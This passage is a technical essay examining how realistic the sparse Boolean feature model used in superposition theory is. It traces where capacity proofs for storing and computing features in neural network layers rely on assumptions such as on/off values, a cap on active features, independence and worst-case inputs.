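# How realistic is the sparse Boolean feature model behind superposition theory?

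## Superposition and the sparse Boolean feature model

Superposition is a way for a neural network layer to represent more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a trained network runs, proposed it to explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data use superposition. Theorists have since tried to establish how much a layer can represent this way, usually by finding how many dimensions a given number of properties requires.

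To prove such a result, a theorist needs a mathematical description of the properties. The usual choice is the sparse Boolean feature model, in which each property is either present or absent and only a few are present at once. The theorems can be correct even if this feature model is a poor description of what a trained language model represents.

### Features and their directions

A layer of width d turns each input, such as a passage of text, into a list of d numbers called its activations, which one can picture as an arrow in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text is a question". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to every text, so a feature has a value even if no network ever processes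 the text. Elhage and colleagues thought a definition this broad was too permissive, because it counts "cat plus car" as just as good a feature as "cat". They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

The theory then assumes that features combine by addition. Each feature i has a fixed arrow wᵢ, its feature direction, and the activation vector h is the sum of these arrows, each scaled by the value xᵢ of its feature:

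h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Here m is the number of features. The network may need a complicated calculation to determine whether a text is in French, but it then represents the result by adding a multiple of the "French" vector to the activations.

If m is no larger than d, all the feature directions can be perpendicular, and no feature interferes with another. Beyond d features, some directions must overlap. But the overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to one another, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with d. Superposition means storing more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

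Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence for superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. The survey also requires that a single decoding procedure recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Without that condition, one could assign a million directions to a ten-dimensional layer and claim that it represents a million features.

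Sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input, makes room for the extra features. A counting argument in *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) shows why. Four neurons that are each on or off have 16 possible states, so they can label 16 different coloured shapes if only one shape appears at a time. If properties can combine freely, four properties use all 16 states, leaving none for a fifth. Real inputs presumably fall between these extremes, and the combinations that rarely occur leave states free for other features.

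### How much the other features disturb a read-out

A later layer has to get the feature values back out. A read-out is a linear function of the activations, sometimes followed by a threshold, that estimates one feature or one function of features. The simplest read-out for feature i takes the inner product of h with wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all features j other than i.

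The first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference, a positive or negative error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with wᵢ. Inactive features have xⱼ = 0, so only features in the support, the set of features active on that input, can interfere.

For random directions the typical size of the interference follows in three steps.

1. Take one overlap, wᵢ·wⱼ, and rotate the axes so that wᵢ lies along the first of them. The overlap is now the first coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/d.
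2. Each overlap enters the sum multiplied by xⱼ, which multiplies its variance by xⱼ². The overlaps with different features are independent, so the variances add, to (1/d) Σ xⱼ².
3. The standard deviation is the square root of that sum: the length of the vector of active feature values, divided by √d.

In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) obtains the same variance as a step toward bounding how often the interference is unusually large. When k features are active, each with value 1, the standard deviation is √(k/d), or very slightly less if feature i is one of the k.

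Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 40 active features. The overlap between two features is typically about 0.03, and the interference from all 40 has a standard deviation of 0.2. A threshold at 0.5 should separate "off" from "on", with a margin of 0.5 on either side. The margin is the amount of interference that can be added before the thresholded read-out flips, and here it equals 2.5 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, an inactive feature crosses the threshold about 0.6% of the time. If the layer stores 10,000 features, that means roughly 60 false alarms on an input with only 40 active features. Widening the layer to 4,000 dimensions halves the standard deviation and reduces the expected number of false alarms to about 0.003.

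Weak feature values shrink the margin. If an active feature can have a value as low as 0.2, the best threshold is near 0.1 and the margin is also 0.1. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that two features can each be perfectly separable by a threshold, but with margins too small for the next layer to compute a usable "both are on" from them. They therefore require the read-out to be within a fixed error ε of the true value, which is stricter than separability.

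A feature can be read out along a direction other than its own. Garg and colleagues draw overlapping "cat" and "happy" arrows and recover both features perfectly by reading each along a line perpendicular to the other's arrow. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's read-out vector and the other features' directions. With more features than dimensions, no choice of read-out vectors removes all of these overlaps.

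### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, so the stored value is h = x₁ − x₂. The estimate of x₁ is ReLU(h), and the estimate of x₂ is ReLU(−h). ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

With on/off values there are only four possible inputs. If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both read-outs correctly give 0. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the read-outs give 1 and 0. If only the second is active, h is −1 and they give 0 and 1. If both are active, the arrows cancel, so h is again 0 and both read-outs wrongly give 0. No decoder could fix this error, because h is the same as when neither feature is active.

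Shi and colleagues calculate the error from sharing a dimension. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the failure has probability p². The error as a share of each feature's variance is p/(1 − p), or about 11% when p is 0.1 and 1% when p is 0.01. A purely linear read-out leaves at least half of a feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h always comes from the other feature. The alternative to sharing is to give the dimension to one feature and always answer 0 for the other. This has an expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

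Elhage and colleagues asked whether training finds such arrangements by itself. They generated m artificial features, each 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the feature values by a matrix W to get d activations, with d smaller than m. It then estimated the original values by applying the transpose of W, adding a bias and taking a ReLU. Each column of W is therefore a feature direction. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance the experimenters chose.

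With five features in two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was 0 on 80% of inputs, it stored the four most important as two opposed pairs, like the pair above. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference when only one feature is active, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too.

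These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Their features also weren't Boolean, since each active feature took a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They called the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and thought an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural.

### The formal model and its assumptions

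Hänni and colleagues state the Boolean version explicitly. The activation vector is the weighted sum given earlier, every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and m is larger than d. At most k of the m features are 1 on any input, where k is far smaller than d. They count the features as linearly represented if every feature has a read-out whose error stays below ε on every allowed input.

Capacity bounds, the theorems on how large d must be or may be, add further assumptions to this core or swap some of it out. The six that recur most often are these:

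| Assumption | Formal statement | In plain words | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off values | Each xᵢ is 0 or 1 | A property is present or absent, with no degrees | Sentiment that ranges from mildly to strongly positive |
| A cap on active features | x₁ + … + xₘ ≤ k | Any one input has only a few of the possible properties | A text with unusually many properties at once |
| Independence | The probability that i and j are both active is the product of their separate probabilities | Knowing that one feature is active tells you nothing about the others | "December" and "Christmas" |
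| Equal importance | Errors on all features have the same weight or the same tolerance ε | A mistake about any feature is as bad as a mistake about any other | A feature that the network's output hardly depends on |
| One direction per feature | Feature i always adds a multiple of the same wᵢ | One arrow captures the whole feature | Days of the week laid out around a circle |
| A rule for which inputs count | Either every x within the cap, or a support fixed or drawn independently of the directions | The guarantee covers an adversary's choice of input, or only typical inputs | Inputs chosen to exploit overlaps, where the guarantee covers only typical ones |

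The table is a composite, and I know of no reason for one theorem to need all six rows. Two of the rows, the strict cap and full independence, cannot both hold exactly, because once k features are active, no others can be. Authors either impose the cap or let each feature switch on independently with a small probability, in which case the number of active features varies around an average.

A layer *stores* features if read-outs can recover the values that went into it. It *computes* with them if it produces new features that the next layer can read. For example, a new feature could indicate whether features 3 and 8 are both active. Hänni and colleagues study this computation for all pairs of features at once.

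### Is the assumption true, and does the bound need it?

The capacity bounds could still apply to real networks even if real features aren't binary or independent. Whether features have these properties has to be measured in trained networks, but finding out if a particular bound still holds without them requires going back to its proof.

The derivation of the interference formula assumes that feature directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together. It does not assume that features are on/off or independent of each other. The formula therefore still holds if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, as long as their directions are random and unrelated. It fails for that pair if training has placed their directions close together, even if every feature is Boolean.

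One of the main lower bounds also depends little on whether features are on/off. Garg and colleagues prove that when feature values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, linear read-outs need a width that grows almost as fast as k² to be accurate on every input within the cap. They prove the same growth when features are strictly 0 or 1 and read-outs only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Evidence that real features take graded values between −1 and 1 would therefore not change this bound.

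The two-feature example does depend on the features being independent. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, both are active on 1 input in 10,000. If the second is instead active on half of the inputs where the first is, both are active on 1 input in 200. The ReLU read-outs then fail fifty times as often and miss about half of each feature's variance instead of 1%.

Whether a theorem gives an upper or lower bound on width also matters. If some width is provably enough for every combination of k features, it is still enough when most of those combinations never occur in practice, though it may be larger than needed. A proof that the same width is *necessary* may no longer apply, because it may rely on the combinations that never occur.

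## Where the capacity proofs use each assumption

Proofs about computing with features use more of the sparse Boolean feature model's assumptions than proofs about storing them. Hänni and colleagues prove an upper bound by building a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with few neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound for similar tasks and build a network that nearly matches that bound.

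### Computing the AND of every pair

The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious method gives each pair of features its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so this method needs 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead use each neuron for many pairs at once. In the simplest version of their construction, every input feature has its own coordinate, so only the outputs are in superposition.

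1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features. Every feature has the same small probability p of being in the subset, and its weight is then 1.
2. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs ReLU(number of active features in its subset − 1). With no active features or one, the output is 0. With two it is 1, and with three it is 2.
3. The read-out for features i and j averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both. There are about p²d of these.

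The bias in step 2 depends on features being 0 or 1. If two features each had the value 0.4, their sum would be 0.8 and the neuron would output 0. A single feature with the value 2 would be enough to make the neuron fire. Circuits over continuous values therefore need a different construction.

The cap on active features limits accidental firing. Suppose feature i is active and feature j is not, so the correct answer is 0. Every neuron in the average receives 1 from feature i, so any other active feature in its subset makes it fire. There are up to k − 1 other active features, each in the subset with probability p, so the read-out averages about (k − 1)p instead of 0. If both features are active, the read-out is too high by about (k − 2)p. If neither is active, a neuron fires only when two other active features are in its subset, and the error is about k²p²/2. With p = 0.05 and three active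 features, the largest of these errors is about 0.1, which is tolerable. With 40 active features, it is nearly 2, which is larger than the signal.

Reducing p shrinks the error but leaves fewer neurons to average over, so the average can land far from its expected value. A concentration inequality bounds the probability of such a deviation for one pair on one input. A union bound then adds these probabilities over all pairs and inputs. If the total is below 1, at least one choice of subsets works for every pair on every input. The cap also helps here by keeping the number of possible inputs to roughly mᵏ.

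The union bound also uses the equal-importance assumption, because it applies the same error limit ε to every pair. The proof doesn't assume that features are independent. Its randomness comes from the choice of subsets, and the resulting layer works even for features that always occur together.

### How large is the logarithm?

Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d and, for fixed k, bound the error by a constant times (log m)⁴/√d. A width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is therefore enough to keep the error below ε. This width grows more slowly than any positive power of m, so with enough features it is far smaller than the number of feature pairs.

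A million features may not be enough. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm or the constant. In base 2, (log m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ when m is a million, so for an error of 0.1 the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the method with one neuron per pair. With natural logarithms, it gives about a quarter as many as that method.

The construction performs much better than this formula suggests. The separate error terms in the proof are at most of order (log m)²/√d, so the eighth power comes from loose bounding. The Chernoff bound, a standard concentration inequality, can also be applied directly to the three steps above, without the logarithms. For a million features with at most three active and an error below 0.25, p = 0.05 and 300,000 neurons are enough. For 20 active features, about 120 million neurons are enough. Both counts are far below the 5 × 10¹¹ pairs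 of features.

In the direct calculation, assuming equal importance adds little to the width. With three active features, ignoring 99% of the pairs would reduce the width by less than 10%, because the width grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Raising the cap on active features from 3 to 20 has a much larger effect, multiplying the width by 400.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias computes the same ANDs. The read-out for a pair adds the outputs of neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If either feature is inactive, the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. If both are active, the neurons with matching signs have larger outputs, so the total is positive. Its size depends on how many other features are active, so a read-out scaled for 20 active features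 would be too high on an input with only 5. The proof therefore assumes that all activation vectors have about the same length, and the appendix adds two layers that bring them to that length.

### Inputs that already overlap

In a real network, the input features would also be in superposition. The AND layer then has to estimate each feature with a read-out before adding the estimates, which introduces interference. The theorem for this case gives a width of order √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same task.

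A rough calculation gives the larger figure. Interference in one read-out has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), and a neuron adds up about pm read-outs. Most of these are for inactive features, but they still contribute errors. If the errors are roughly independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √(pmk/d). With p near 1/√d, this is below 1 only if d is larger than (mk)^(2/3).

### Error correction between layers

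Every AND layer leaves small errors in its outputs. If the next layer used these outputs directly, the errors could grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each AND layer. It works as follows:

1. It estimates every feature with the existing read-outs.
2. It adds each estimate, with random signs, to a random set of about √(d/k) neurons.
3. It rounds the total in each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A sum of eight ReLUs does this, forming a staircase that is flat within 1/3 of each whole number.
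4. A new read-out for each feature averages over that feature's neurons, taking the signs into account.

If all features are 0 or 1, the correct total in every neuron is a whole number, so rounding removes any error smaller than 1/3. But rounding also removes information from graded features. A feature with the value 0.3 contributes 0.3 or −0.3 to each of its neurons, and the layer rounds this to 0 wherever no other feature is active. Error correction can therefore delete a graded feature, whereas the AND layer gives a somewhat wrong answer when values aren't exactly 0 or 1.

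The cap matters because active features can share neurons. If three of them add 1 to the same neuron, the correct total is 3, but the staircase reduces it to 2. The proof assumes that k, the number of active features, is below d^(1/3) so that such collisions are rare. For a layer of width d = 4,096, that limit is 16.

Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to imitate a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer and a depth up to any fixed power of m. The network needs two layers for each circuit layer and a width of order m^(2/3)k², again ignoring logarithms. This width is smaller than m only if k is below m^(1/6), which is 10 when m is a million. With a million features and 20 of them active, the formula gives four million neurons, before including any logarithms or constants.

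The theorem excludes every input on which any layer of the circuit has more than k active features. It also allows failures on a negligible fraction of the remaining inputs, one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/m. The first exclusion matters more because a sparse input does not guarantee sparse intermediate layers. Computing every pairwise AND turns 40 active features into 780, and a layer of NOT gates is worse, turning k active features into m − k. The sparse Boolean feature model therefore has to hold for every intermediate result as well as the input.

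### A lower bound from counting tasks

Adler and Shavit consider a family of tasks. Each task consists of m′ pairs of features and the order in which their ANDs are output. For example, output 1 might be "3 AND 8" and output 2 "5 AND 21". One architecture must be able to perform every task in the family, with only its parameters changing between tasks.

Two different tasks need different parameters, because the same parameters would give the same outputs for both. There must therefore be at least as many possible parameter settings as tasks. Even if the pairs are fixed and only their order varies, there are m′! tasks, so the parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′.

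Adler and Shavit convert a bound on bits into a bound on neurons by assuming a constant number of bits per parameter and weight matrices of size d by d. With a fixed number of layers, the network holds on the order of d² bits, so computing m′ outputs requires d to be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. For a million outputs, log₂(m′!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a network with one square matrix would need at least 4,300 neurons at one bit per parameter, or about 1,075 at 16 bits.

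This argument uses very little of the feature model. It makes no assumption about feature directions or the kind of read-out. On/off values make the tasks easy to count, but the bound also applies to networks that compute ANDs correctly for graded values, because they must also do so for 0 and 1. The proof only uses inputs with two active features, and allowing more can't make the task easier.

The proof uses equal importance when it allows the network to make mistakes. Suppose the task is to compute 1,000 ANDs of 1,000 features. Only 1,000 of the 499,500 inputs with two active features make any of these ANDs true, so a network that always outputs 0 is right on 99.8% of such inputs. To rule out such a network, Adler and Shavit judge it only on the m′ inputs that each make one AND true, which gives every AND the same weight, however rarely it would be true in practice. The bound still has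 order √(m′ log m′) even if the network is wrong on any fixed fraction of these inputs below half.

The bound also depends on requiring the outputs in a fixed order. If a network only has to compute the right set of ANDs in any order, the m′! orderings no longer count as separate tasks, and the bound for a network without errors falls to m′ log₂(P/m′) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. If the network may be wrong on up to an eighth of the test inputs, the proven bound is only of order m′ bits.

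### A construction for two active features

For inputs with at most two active features, Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes any m′ ANDs exactly, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Its width is of order √m′ log m′, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log m′). For a million outputs, ignoring constants, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000.

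In the simplest case, each feature appears in only a few of the ANDs. The network assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of its input features there. A bias of −1 and a ReLU then detect whether both are active, as in the construction of Hänni and colleagues. The network averages over the channel, writes the answer onto a new random set of neurons, and uses thresholds to remove the remaining noise. Adler and Shavit report that small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent also develop output channels, which suggests that the mechanism isn't just a proof device.

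Output channels work if each feature appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the ANDs, which is about 32 when there are a million ANDs. A feature that appears in many more ANDs would spread over too many neurons. When both features in an AND are this common, the construction gives each feature one random set of neurons and uses the overlaps between sets, much as Hänni and colleagues do. ANDs that combine a common feature with a rarer one need a mix of the two methods.

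This mixed case depends on at most two features being active. Some features may be common, appearing in more than √m′ of the ANDs, and two of these together would activate a large share of the neurons. The construction includes a gate that detects this and sets all the mixed outputs to 0. That is correct when only those two features are active, because another part of the network computes their AND. But if a third, rarer feature is also active, its AND with one of the common features may be an output that should be 1, and the gate wrongly sets it to 0.

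To handle more active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the network and randomly divide the input features among them. The answer for a pair is correct if some copy contains both of its features and none of the other k − 2 active ones. A given division does this with probability 1/2^(k−1), so the number of copies needed grows exponentially with k. A union bound over all pairs and inputs gives a total of order k·2ᵏ·log m copies.

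At k = 20, k·2ᵏ is about 2 × 10⁷. For a million features, the logarithm multiplies this by 20, giving about 4 × 10⁸ copies. If the network also has a million outputs, each copy has about 20,000 neurons, so the total is more than 8 × 10¹² neurons, whereas one neuron per output would take only a million. Ignoring constants, the construction at k = 20 saves neurons only for networks with more than roughly 10²² outputs. With a million features and a million outputs, it already uses several times more neurons than outputs at k = 3.

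I don't think this is evidence that the size of trained networks must grow exponentially with the number of active features, k. The exponential factor comes from working around one gate, and Adler and Shavit say that most other parts of their construction work for any constant k. Their lower bound doesn't grow with k, and the width in the deep-circuit theorem of Hänni and colleagues grows only as k². The size needed for 20 or 40 active features lies between the proven bounds, which are very far apart.

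Some limit on the number of active features seems necessary. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that if a single layer with noticeably fewer than m′/log m′ neurons worked for any number of active features, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This conjecture in complexity theory concerns how quickly an algorithm can check whether a collection of 0/1 vectors contains a perpendicular pair.

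### One fixed task or any task in a family

The two papers' widths can seem contradictory. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. If m′ is that large, √(m′ log m′) is about 4.4 million, but by the direct calculation above, 300,000 neurons can compute all the pairs when at most three features are active.

The lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform any task in a large family. Computing every pairwise AND is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to record which pairs to compute. The read-outs identify each AND, and Hänni and colleagues don't count them as part of the network. Their first construction also gives each input feature its own coordinate, so its weight matrix has 300,000 rows and a million columns, many more parameters than a square matrix with 300,000 rows. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier form of this construction beats their bound because its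 inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

The same distinction qualifies the claim that computing needs exponentially more width than storing. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order log m′ is enough to store m′ features, but computing them takes at least √(m′ log m′). Shi and colleagues limit this comparison to fixed-depth networks that can compute every task in a specified family, so it doesn't show that any particular set of outputs needs that much width.

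In response to the objection that a trained language model is one network with one set of parameters, Adler and Shavit argue that their lower bound applies to the architecture before training, when it must be able to learn many different functions. They sketch how one might count those functions by training on shuffled versions of a text, but they don't prove that the resulting models would differ enough. Their argument also assumes that the family of functions is realistic. If natural data leads to only a small share of the possible functions, the number of bits falls to the logarithm of the number of functions in that share.

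Both teams acknowledge that their feature models may be far from real networks. Hänni and colleagues think features with more than two values, including continuous ones, may be common, and they leave open whether a significant fraction of features are sparse. They also say that their criterion for linear representation might need revision, and that their whole view of the computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". Adler and Shavit list as limitations their restriction to structured Boolean functions, the exponential growth with the number of active features, and the reliance of their sharpest lower bounds on ordered outputs.

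| Result | Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| AND of every pair, Hänni and colleagues | On/off values | A bias of −1 gives 0 for one active feature and 1 for two |
| AND of every pair | At most k active features | Limits accidental firing and the number of inputs in the union bound |
| AND of every pair | Equal importance | The union bound holds every pair to the same error, at a small cost in width |
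| AND with random weights | Activation vectors of similar length | One scale for the read-out works on all inputs |
| Error correction | On/off values | Correct neuron totals are whole numbers, so rounding removes small errors |
| Error correction | k below d^(1/3) | Few neurons receive contributions from three or more active features |
| Deep circuits | At most k active features in every layer | Each AND and error-correction layer stays within its own limits |
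| Lower bound, Adler and Shavit | One architecture for all tasks, with ordered outputs | Provides the m′! tasks to count |
| Lower bound | Constant bits per parameter, fixed depth and square matrices | Converts the number of bits into a number of neurons |
| Lower bound with errors | Equal weight on inputs that make one AND true | Rules out a network that always outputs 0 |
| Exact construction | At most two active features | Allows the gate to set all mixed outputs to 0 safely |
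| Extension to larger k | At most k active features | Determines the number of copies, of order k·2ᵏ·log m |

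## Random inputs against worst-case inputs

A layer can read its features correctly on almost every input and still fail on one chosen to make the errors add up. A worst-case guarantee covers every input with at most k active features, while a typical-input guarantee holds with high probability if the active features are chosen independently of the feature directions. For linear read-outs, the worst-case guarantee needs a width that grows roughly as k², while the typical-input guarantee needs one that grows as k, ignoring logarithms.

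### Aligned and random interference

The difference between random and worst-case inputs comes from the signs of the overlaps between feature directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions. Any two feature directions overlap by 1/7 or −1/7, so each active feature raises or lowers every other read-out by 1/7.

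Suppose three features are active. If all three raise the read-out of an inactive feature, that read-out reaches 3/7. If two of them lower the read-out of the third, it falls from 1 to 5/7. A threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 therefore works on every such input. With four active features, the read-out of an inactive feature can reach 4/7 and that of an active one can fall to 4/7, so no threshold works on every input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at least one feature has enough overlaps of both signs for both to happen, so the worst-case guarantee holds only up to three active features.

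Yet the input in their example has six active features, and a single threshold identifies all six. Six overlaps of 1/7 add up to 6/7 if they all have the same sign. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √6/7, or about 0.35.

With k active features, k overlaps of size μ add up to kμ when they all have the same sign and to about √k·μ when their signs are random. A typical overlap is about 1/√d, where d is the width, so keeping the total below a fixed error requires d to grow as k² when the signs match and as k when they are random.

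### Linear read-outs that work on every input

Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is enough for linear read-outs to work on every input with at most k active features. They make every overlap smaller than ε/k, so k of them can't add up to more than the allowed error ε.

Random directions achieve this. If every coordinate is 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a coin flip, the overlap of two directions is the average of d coin flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that an overlap exceeds μ to 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²exp(−dμ²/2). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ gives

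d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

and μ = ε/k turns the first factor into 2k²/ε².

The lower bound is harder to prove. It isn't enough to show that many directions in a small space must crowd together, because a feature's read-out vector can differ from its own direction. Garg and colleagues even construct a layer in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and every read-out still works. The proof therefore puts the overlaps between read-out vectors and feature directions in a table with m rows and m columns and argues by contradiction:

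1. All the vectors have d coordinates, so the table has rank at most d. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
3. Draw a line between every such pair of features. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, gives the minimum number of lines when every large group contains a connected pair. Here it implies that some feature's read-out vector overlaps by more than ε/k with the directions of at least 2k other features.
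4. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. Activating these k features together produces an error above ε, which contradicts the assumption that the read-outs work on every input.

The resulting lower bound is of order k² log(m/k)/log k, which nearly matches the upper bound. The constant is unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum width for any particular m and k. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each read-out doesn't change the order of the bound.

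The factor of k² comes from reading the features linearly, since the activations of a much narrower layer can still determine all the features. Classical results in compressed sensing, which studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, show that every k-sparse input can be recovered exactly from order k log(m/k) dimensions. One recovery method picks the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activations.

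A single linear read-out can't perform this search, but several layers together might. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement this kind of iterative decoding, and infers that language models could store features more densely than linear read-outs can recover. However, models that are capable of this may not learn to do it in training.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the worst case for a layer that reads each feature along its own direction. With random Gaussian directions, the guarantee covers inputs with up to order √(d/log m) active features. With an equiangular tight frame, an evenly spread set of directions whose overlaps all have the same size, it covers up to order √d. The example with 50 features is such a frame. But at most d(d+1)/2 directions in d dimensions can have overlaps of equal size, so the number of features can't grow exponentially with d as it can with random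 directions.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an exact test for any set of directions. For each feature, the test adds the k largest positive overlaps to the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative ones. Some threshold works for that feature on every allowed input if and only if the total is below the squared length of the feature's direction. One could run this test on directions estimated from a trained model, though they apply it only to Gaussian matrices and equiangular tight frames.

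### Two kinds of typical input

Vompa fixes the support first and then draws the feature directions at random. The interference in one read-out exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this probability over all m features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This width grows as k log m. The sum runs over features only, because the support was fixed in advance. To test how tight the bound is, Vompa simulated layers with 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active features, with 40,000 trials for each combination. As failures became rare, their frequency approached the normal approximation, which is somewhat lower than the bound.

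Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the directions and switch each feature on independently with the same probability p. The bias of each read-out subtracts the average interference, so only fluctuations around that average can cause errors. If the directions are evenly spread, no two overlap much, and the expected number of active features is well below d/log m, then all features are read out correctly with high probability.

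These theorems have similar formulas but different assumptions. Vompa's theorem holds for any fixed support, so features can occur together in any pattern, but it requires random directions. The directions can be carefully arranged in the theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which instead requires independent features. Neither theorem covers the combination of arranged directions and correlated features that a trained network probably has.

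### A million features with twenty active

Take a million features, of which 20 are active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. An error below 0.5 means that a threshold at 0.5 reads every on/off feature correctly. For a typical input, Vompa's formula gives

d = (2 × 20/0.5²) × ln(2 × 10⁶/0.01) = 160 × 19.11 ≈ 3,060.

For all inputs, the argument of Garg and colleagues limits each overlap to 0.5/20 = 0.025, which gives

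d = (2/0.025²) × (2 ln 10⁶ + ln 100) = 3,200 × (27.63 + 4.61) ≈ 103,000.

Both widths are sufficient, but a narrower layer might also work. The 1% failure probability also means different things in the two calculations. In the first, it is an average over random directions, so a particular layer might fail on more or less than 1% of its inputs. If inputs are drawn independently of the directions, at most one random layer in ten fails on more than 10% of them. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the random directions are unsuitable, and otherwise the layer works on every input.

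Part of the gap between 3,060 and 103,000 comes from the method of proof. The second calculation requires all 500 billion pairs to have small overlaps, although one larger overlap does no harm unless others add to it. A tighter calculation extends Vompa's formula from one support to N supports at once by replacing 2m/δ with 2mN/δ:

| Inputs covered | N | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| One input, fixed before the directions are drawn | 1 | 3,060 |
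| Ten trillion inputs, fixed before the directions are drawn | 10¹³ | 7,850 |
| Every input with at most 20 active features | about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ | 40,500 |

The last row also explains the factor of k². The logarithm of the number of possible supports is roughly k ln(m/k), which multiplies the k already in the formula. But a layer needs only 7,850 dimensions to handle ten trillion different inputs, as long as the directions don't depend on the inputs.

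For random directions, much of the remaining gap between random and worst-case inputs is real. Among a million random overlaps with one feature in d dimensions, the 20 largest average about 4.3/√d. With this value, the exact test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows that below about 29,000 dimensions, an adversary can choose an input that makes a typical feature's threshold fail. For a fixed input, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 2,600 dimensions, slightly below Vompa's 3,060. The worst case therefore needs at least ten times the width here. Better-arranged directions might reduce this, but Garg and colleagues' lower bound shows that the nearly quadratic growth is unavoidable.

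Other sources of error can matter as much as the choice of guarantee. Reserving half of the allowed error in Vompa's formula for noise unrelated to the features quadruples the width needed for a typical input, to about 12,200. Vompa notes that this fixed split is pessimistic because large interference and large noise rarely coincide.

### Computing ANDs on random inputs

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how wide a layer must be for the next layer to compute the AND of every pair of its features. They use random Gaussian directions and choose the k active features uniformly at random. Every AND has its own output unit, so d is the width of the layer that stores the features. Hänni and colleagues instead tried to minimise the number of neurons that compute the ANDs.

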